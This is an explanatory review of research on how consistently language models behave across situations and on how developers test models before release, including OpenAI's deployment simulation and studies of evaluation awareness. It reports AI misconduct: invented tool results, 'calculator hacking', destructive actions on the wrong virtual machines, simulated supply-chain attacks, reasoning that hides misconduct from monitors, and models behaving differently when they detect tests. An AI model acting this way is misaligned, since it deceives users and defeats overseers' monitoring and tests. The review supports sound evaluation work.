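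The huge difference between Claude and Llama in the table is weak evidence that Claude has a steady way of working and Llama does not. All three Llama systems ran in one harness, SWE-agent, and Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The gap disappeared when they compared the 12 numbers directly, without the prediction step, with all six systems scoring between 0.28 and 0.54. The prediction program was only moderately accurate, so it may account for more of the difference than the agents do. A system can also score high by failing in the same way every time.

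### Taking risks with drones, patients and money

Many users would like to know how cautious an agent is before they trust it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone through unpredictable wind, decide how urgently patients needed care and invest money in a simulated market. Each model did each task 100 times, each time rating the danger from 0 to 100 and making a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. They then estimated how aggressively each model acted at each danger rating, to try to distinguish a model that fails to detect a risk from one that detects it and takes it anyway.

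Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with drones and the most cautious with patients and money. When Grok 4 is included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33, because its move from one end of the ranking to the other reverses five of the 15 pairs of models.

Sun and colleagues treat Grok 4 as an exception and call risk attitude a stable property of most of the models. The tendency is probably real for the other five models, which fall in the same order in all three rankings. Leaving out an awkward case after seeing the results is usually suspicious, but if the three rankings were random, there would be less than a 1 in 2,400 chance of finding any one model whose removal made them all identical.

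A hospital still couldn't rely on a ranking from one task, because it doesn't show which model will be the exception. Someone who tested Grok 4 only on drones would have expected it to be the most reckless of the six models, but it turned out to be the most cautious. Differences in measurement may explain part of this reversal. In the drone task, the models rated the danger only after finishing, and the researchers inferred each model's decision from how often it corrected its course. In the other two tasks, the models chose an urgency level or an investment directly.

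The researchers also compared the six models with 100 people and found that the people varied much more. This is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that training has pushed the models towards one attitude, because a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of 100.

### Asking a model about itself

Questionnaires require much less computation than thousands of runs, but the one Zhao and colleagues tested predicted models' behaviour poorly. They compared their six behavioural dimensions with models' scores on a Big Five questionnaire. Extraversion should go with energetic wording, for example, but the correlation was 0.07. The strongest correlation among the pairs they expected to match was 0.20, and it went in the wrong direction. Some of the pairs are doubtful matches, since a model that writes "Great, let me check" isn't necessarily extraverted in any human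 sense.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected the questionnaire was at fault, because Big Five scores predict specific acts poorly even in people. They also asked 11 models about the specific behaviour each test would measure, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. The other tests covered *sycophancy* (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

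When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, answers about a specific behaviour correlated with that behaviour in the test at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The average of about 0.40 is in the range that researchers find in people. The highest correlations for Big Five traits were only 0.06 or 0.07. For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so models that stated a stronger intention to be unbiased tended to give more stereotyped responses. The average correlation also varied greatly between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

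However, the questionnaire was part of the situation, whereas in ordinary use no questionnaire comes first. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy, such as playing cautiously, tends to adopt it. When the researchers moved the test to a new conversation, the link between answers and behaviour remained for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour did not recur from one conversation to the next, so it is hard to see how any questionnaire could have predicted it. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers steadier but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

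### Why the studies seem to disagree

Read quickly, these studies contradict each other about whether language models have stable traits. They drew the line around the agent in different places, divided situations at different grains and measured different kinds of consistency:

| Study | The agent | What counted as a different situation | What had to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | A model | A different story before the same choice | Average level |
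| Yu and colleagues | A model, alone or in a harness | A different imagined place or event | Average questionnaire score |
| Zhao and colleagues | A model, with average harness effects removed | A different category of task | Rank order of models' averages |
| Banerjee and Raichura | A model in its harness | A different software problem | Pattern of single runs |
| Sun and colleagues | A model | Drones, patients or money | Rank order of models |
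| Kocielnik and colleagues | A model with particular settings and instructions | A new conversation | Link between answers and behaviour |

Shaw and colleagues think their results challenge the assumption that models have stable values, whereas Sun and colleagues find a stable attitude to risk. But models' scores can change with the situation while their ranking stays the same. In Shaw and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 was the best of the four models and Llama the worst, both without a story and after an unpleasant one. Only Qwen and Gemma swapped ranks. Four models are too few to prove much, but the same data can support both an effect of the situation and a lasting difference between agents.

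Zhao and colleagues' findings conflict with Banerjee and Raichura's mostly because the two studies average differently. Models, like people, can keep their rank order in averages over many runs even when each one's individual runs vary widely. Zhao and colleagues also define situations more broadly, so all of Banerjee and Raichura's problems would fall into just one of their 12 categories.

Both studies found self-reported Big Five scores nearly useless. Kocielnik and colleagues got better results by asking specific questions, mostly in the same conversation, and by comparing one model with itself under about 54 combinations of settings and instructions, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared different models. Neither study shows whether a buyer could use specific questions to predict which of two models will behave better.

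To separate the effects of the model, the harness and the task, a researcher would have to run every model in every harness on every task several times, then split the variation using generalizability theory. Sun and colleagues came closest. They ran every model on every task 100 times but did not compare harnesses.

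## Checking that AI test scenarios represent deployment

The same model can behave very differently when it runs in another harness or when an irrelevant story comes before the request. To predict how a new model will behave after release, developers therefore need test scenarios that resemble its future use, including the tools, instructions and earlier conversation. Testers can write scenarios by hand, have another model generate them, collect requests that caused problems before, or sample ordinary use.

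### What each source of scenarios can support

A handwritten scenario can cover an event that has never happened or that would be too risky to try in reality. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated settings for behaviour such as whistleblowing and self-preservation, with some external safeguards switched off. More recently, according to the trade-press outlet Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra carried out software supply-chain attacks in simulated environments, using fake identities. Such a result shows that a model will do something under the test conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model will do it in deployment, because nobody knows how often similar situations will arise.

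Generated scenarios take less work to produce, so a tester can cover many more variations. For example, testers can use Anthropic's tool Petri to run whole invented conversations with a model and look for deception, help with misuse and other serious failings. But the mix of scenarios depends on the generating model and its instructions. Even across a thousand generated scenarios, the simulated customers may all write longer and clearer messages than real customers do.

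Requests that caused trouble before are useful in tests because they are real. OpenAI keeps a set called Challenging Prompts, taken from conversations in which its earlier models misbehaved. The set shows whether a new model still fails in known ways, but it favours the new model in a comparison. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 1% of conversations, but in different ones. On 1,000 conversations chosen because the old model failed, the old model will look much worse, although both fail equally often overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, reports a similar effect in a set of attacks. Older models did worse partly because the attacks had been designed to defeat earlier models.

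Only a sample of ordinary use, the AI equivalent of Brunswik's representative design, supports a direct estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. But such a sample misses rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit for its own method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. These samples also describe past use, and usually only the developer can see them.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation, step by step

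A model that has not been released has no users whose conversations a tester could sample. OpenAI's method, published in June 2026, borrows the openings of conversations that people had with the previous model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
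2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the grading instructions for each. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies by the same instructions and compare the rates.

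They tried this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using the 1.3 million conversations described earlier, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's emotional dependence, and nine concerned misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation.

The new model writes only one reply to each opening. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But every opening longer than one message contains replies by the old model. If the new model tends to make lonely users depend on it over 50 messages, the openings will not include the conversations it would have created.

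The sampling frame also leaves out a lot of use, as described in the opening section, and these gaps may matter more for some behaviours than for others. People might well use temporary chats, which OpenAI excluded, for requests they don't want on record, and a business that connects its own software to the model may give it very different instructions from ChatGPT's.

### How good the forecasts were

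The most quoted result compares how well the simulation and the Challenging Prompts predicted whether each of nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common at each of three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

The simulation clearly did better than the Challenging Prompts, but by less than the percentages suggest. Williams and colleagues counted a tie as a miss, and three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without the three ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the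 simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, which simply assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. It didn't. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. The two methods did well on different behaviours, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

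| Behaviour | No-change forecast (GPT-5.2's real rate) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

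In *calculator hacking*, the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but it tripled, which accounts for the 21-fold error mentioned in the opening section. The no-change forecast was off by a factor of only about three.

OpenAI also reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the no-change forecast does about as well for GPT-5.4. Based on the published rates, it is also typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and its correlation is roughly 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method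 that gets the order roughly right will have a high correlation.

However, a no-change forecast can't provide a warning of change, and such warnings are the main reason to test a model before release. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. But a developer has to decide whether to believe a warning without knowing which rates will change. The simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more for eight of the 20 behaviours. Five of these rates then moved in the forecast direction and three moved the other way.

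Comparing one simulation with another is safer than comparing a simulation with real data, because an error that affects both simulations will cancel out. For harassment, GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4, higher than GPT-5.2's 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave only 36.5, so comparing it with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly suggested a large improvement. A simulation of GPT-5.2 had given 37.6, so comparing the two simulations would have shown only a tiny difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares simulations of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with simulations of GPT-5.5. For example, it forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

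The evidence that the simulation can find new kinds of misbehaviour comes from one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automatic search would have found it before release. The researchers know of no other new kind in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The search can therefore work for a fairly common behaviour, but one success is weak evidence about how many rarer ones it would miss.

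### A company testing its own method

OpenAI invented the method, chose the behaviours, supplied the grading model and holds the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. The grading is a particular concern because the same model grades both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half the hate speech in both, the forecast can look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

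To their credit, the researchers registered their hypotheses publicly and reported the one that failed. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. The table shows the April forecasts, which they made before anyone on the team looked at the real rates on 21 April.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. With these corrected, the simulation estimated rates better than the Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of content, down from eight. The corrected comparison still passes the usual test of statistical significance, but the researchers say that readers should not treat it as a confirmed prediction.

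A more serious weakness appeared at the next releases. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation too much. The strongest argument for deployment simulation is that anyone can later compare the forecast with what happened. It is sensible to improve the method, but a developer who changes it at each release has to keep a copy of the old version running to make that comparison.

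### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment

An invented example shows how Williams and colleagues separated the effect of changed conversations from that of an unfaithful environment. The rates are for some behaviour per 100,000 replies:

| Model writing the reply | Openings | Environment | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's users | Simulated | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's users | Simulated | 25 |
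| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's users | Real | 50 |

The first two rows differ only in their conversations, which account for a factor of 1.25, and the last two differ only in their environment, which accounts for a factor of 2. Together, these differences make the forecast of 20 too low by a factor of 2.5.

The environment caused most of the largest real errors. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the product's, which they say they have since fixed. The July 2026 results for GPT-5.5 partly support this. Simulating that model on its own users' conversations gave rates typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct, though several of the misconduct errors were still too large to be chance.

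Conversations can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes adjusted the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not be responsible for all of the variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of spreading the sample over several weeks or months.

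### Simulating an agent's tools

An AI agent that works on software may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. A tester can rarely recreate all of those files and services exactly. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be worse, because it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, they had the complete code as it stood at the time. The simulating model could consult the record of the original task, a working copy of the code, a database of real tool results from other conversations, and read-only connections to network services. If the new agent issued the same command as the original agent, the simulating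 model could return the same result, including any error message.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real and the simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it was only guessing. However, the judge and the simulating model were both versions of GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the instructions of both over eight rounds. In a later test on GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, OpenAI reports 42%.

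Realistic tool results matter only if they lead to realistic behaviour. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with simulated tools gave rates of misconduct close to the real ones. Serious misconduct here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The simulation showed it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's monitoring of employees' real use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead.

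That agreement is encouraging, but employees of an AI company are unusual users, and the system card warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. The results also depend on what the monitor can detect. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misconduct for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the drop may come from misconduct it missed.

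### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers could run a deployment simulation themselves if they had suitable conversations to start from. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of behaviour in those replies with the rates in private use.

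The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but would often be wrong about which model does better.

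*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when tested on conversation openings from WildChat as in real use, even though the conversations are years older than the behaviour. Old openings can therefore reveal failures that never occurred in the original conversations. But WildChat is a poor match for current use in other ways. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

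The match is worst for work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll say that the errors for six behaviours connected with such work were about 37 times as large as those for the others. This figure deserves little weight, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misconduct, which include those six. It is still plausible that errors are larger for work with tools, because WildChat contains hardly any long tasks that use them.

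Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grading model, the average error for misconduct on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Some behaviours are harder than others to judge without this reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealing uncertainty.

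A public collection also lets researchers test models from rival companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

The agreement is surprising, because Petri's invented conversations are designed to test for dangerous behaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Ordinary conversations may reveal something that carries over to dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mainly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which. The scores from both methods also follow similar trends over time, so the models' release dates may account for part of the agreement.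 The judge was an OpenAI model, which might have judged OpenAI's models leniently. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

### When the agent can tell that it is being tested

Being tested is also part of an agent's situation, and the agent may detect it. Williams and colleagues looked for this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it, which they call *metagaming*.

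| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
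| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In the online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, one commenter wrote that tool errors and other unexpected events seem to make models suspicious in both real and simulated use.

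A model's ability to detect tests matters if detection changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and 2% of those it thinks are tests. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 2%, or 9.6%, of real situations. In a test that it recognises 99% of the time, it misbehaves in only about 2.1%. A test can also overestimate misbehaviour, because a model may be careless if it thinks it is in a toy environment where nothing is at stake.

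The independent researcher Igor Ivanov points out that testers only need a model to be unable to distinguish tests from real use, even if it sometimes suspects a test. By that standard, suspicion rates of 5.1% in the simulation and 5.4% in real use are an excellent result. He says his own LURE scenarios were also indistinguishable from real conversations, which would mean that realistic tests don't have to come from private records.

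The figure for deployment simulation comes from an easy case, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an old model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are reassuring on this point. It showed metagaming more often than GPT-5.5 in a set of conventional tests, but hardly ever in simulated deployment.

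### Detecting a test without acting on it

A test with a detection rate near 100% may still be useful. The copy of GPT-5.2 was shown the finished conversation and asked a direct question, while a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. In the group of scheming tests, the copy recognised nearly all of the conversations in each of the 15 sets of scenarios, but in eight of those sets the working model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. One large set, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety test, accounts for most of the 26.8% in the table.

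A model may also notice the test and behave as it would have anyway, just as a careful driver drives much the same with an examiner in the car. But a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence it, so even if the reasoning never mentions the test, noticing it may still have changed the model's behaviour.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who normally know when they are taking part in an experiment. In 1962 Martin Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for the cues that reveal what an experimenter expects. He had found that volunteers kept doing tedious, pointless work for hours, apparently because they trusted that it had some scientific purpose and wanted to be good participants. The time they spent on it in the experiment was a poor guide to how long they would do such work at home.

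One of Orne's remedies was to describe the procedure to people who would not go through it and ask how they would behave. If their answers match the experiment's results, the real participants could have worked out what the experimenter expected, but they did not necessarily act on it. Asking a copy of GPT-5.2 to classify finished conversations gives the same kind of evidence, since it measures what the model could have noticed.

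The comparison is limited because Orne's volunteers knew they were in an experiment and mostly had to guess its purpose, while a language model first has to work out whether it is being tested. Testers of language models also have an advantage over Orne. They can check whether a cue affects a model's behaviour by running the same scenario again with only that cue removed, and the model will remember nothing of the first run.

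There is some evidence that detecting a test affects a model's results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such detection has already influenced the outcomes of alignment tests. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed connected with recognising tests. The share of cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing internal features can have other effects, so the experiment is not proof, but it is more direct evidence than a detection rate.

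A model's ability to recognise tests also complicates claims that training has made it safer. OpenAI trained its model o3 to reason about rules against scheming, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company acknowledged that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the result. To find out, a tester would need scenarios that the model recognises as tests equally rarely before and after the training.

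### Situations that no past record contains

All these methods of sampling real use assume that future situations will resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues list events that could change the mix of situations, including new products, new connections to other companies' tools, changes in privacy settings and the time of year. They warn that the method's success across several GPT-5 models is not evidence that it would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

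A more capable model can create new situations because users give it work they would never have given its predecessor, and because it gets further with old work. If an earlier agent stopped after 20 steps, its records contain no 200th step, so a tester has no starting point for simulating one. Simulated tools also help less here, because the record of the original task becomes less useful once the new agent takes different steps.

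Deployment simulation starts from a message that a user has just sent, but a new product may have to act without one. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", which it describes as always-on agents that use the model. Such an agent may have to decide what to do when nobody has written to it for hours, and ChatGPT conversations contain no examples of this.

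Testers can at least calculate how much they don't know. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, which it could not do before, and expects refund requests to make up 5% of messages. If the assistant still fails on 1.75% of the other messages, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1.75% + 0.05 × p

where p is the unknown failure rate for refunds. The overall rate could therefore be anything from 1.7% to 6.7%. Handwritten refund scenarios can narrow this range, but only if they resemble the requests that customers will make. And the 5% is itself a guess, since some customers may start to complain more when they learn that a machine can pay them back.

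The shop could then offer refunds to a small, randomly chosen group of customers and sample their conversations, which would provide the first real evidence about both numbers. OpenAI has done something similar internally. Its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol for coding used openings from employees' work with GPT-5.5 and with an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sample already included some situations that the new model had helped to create.

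This kind of trial is suitable only for failures that the shop can afford. If a mistaken refund costs £20, the shop can accept a few while it learns. If one clever message could make the assistant empty the shop's account, the shop has to test for that in a simulated shop, and limit how much the assistant can pay out, before any customer uses it.
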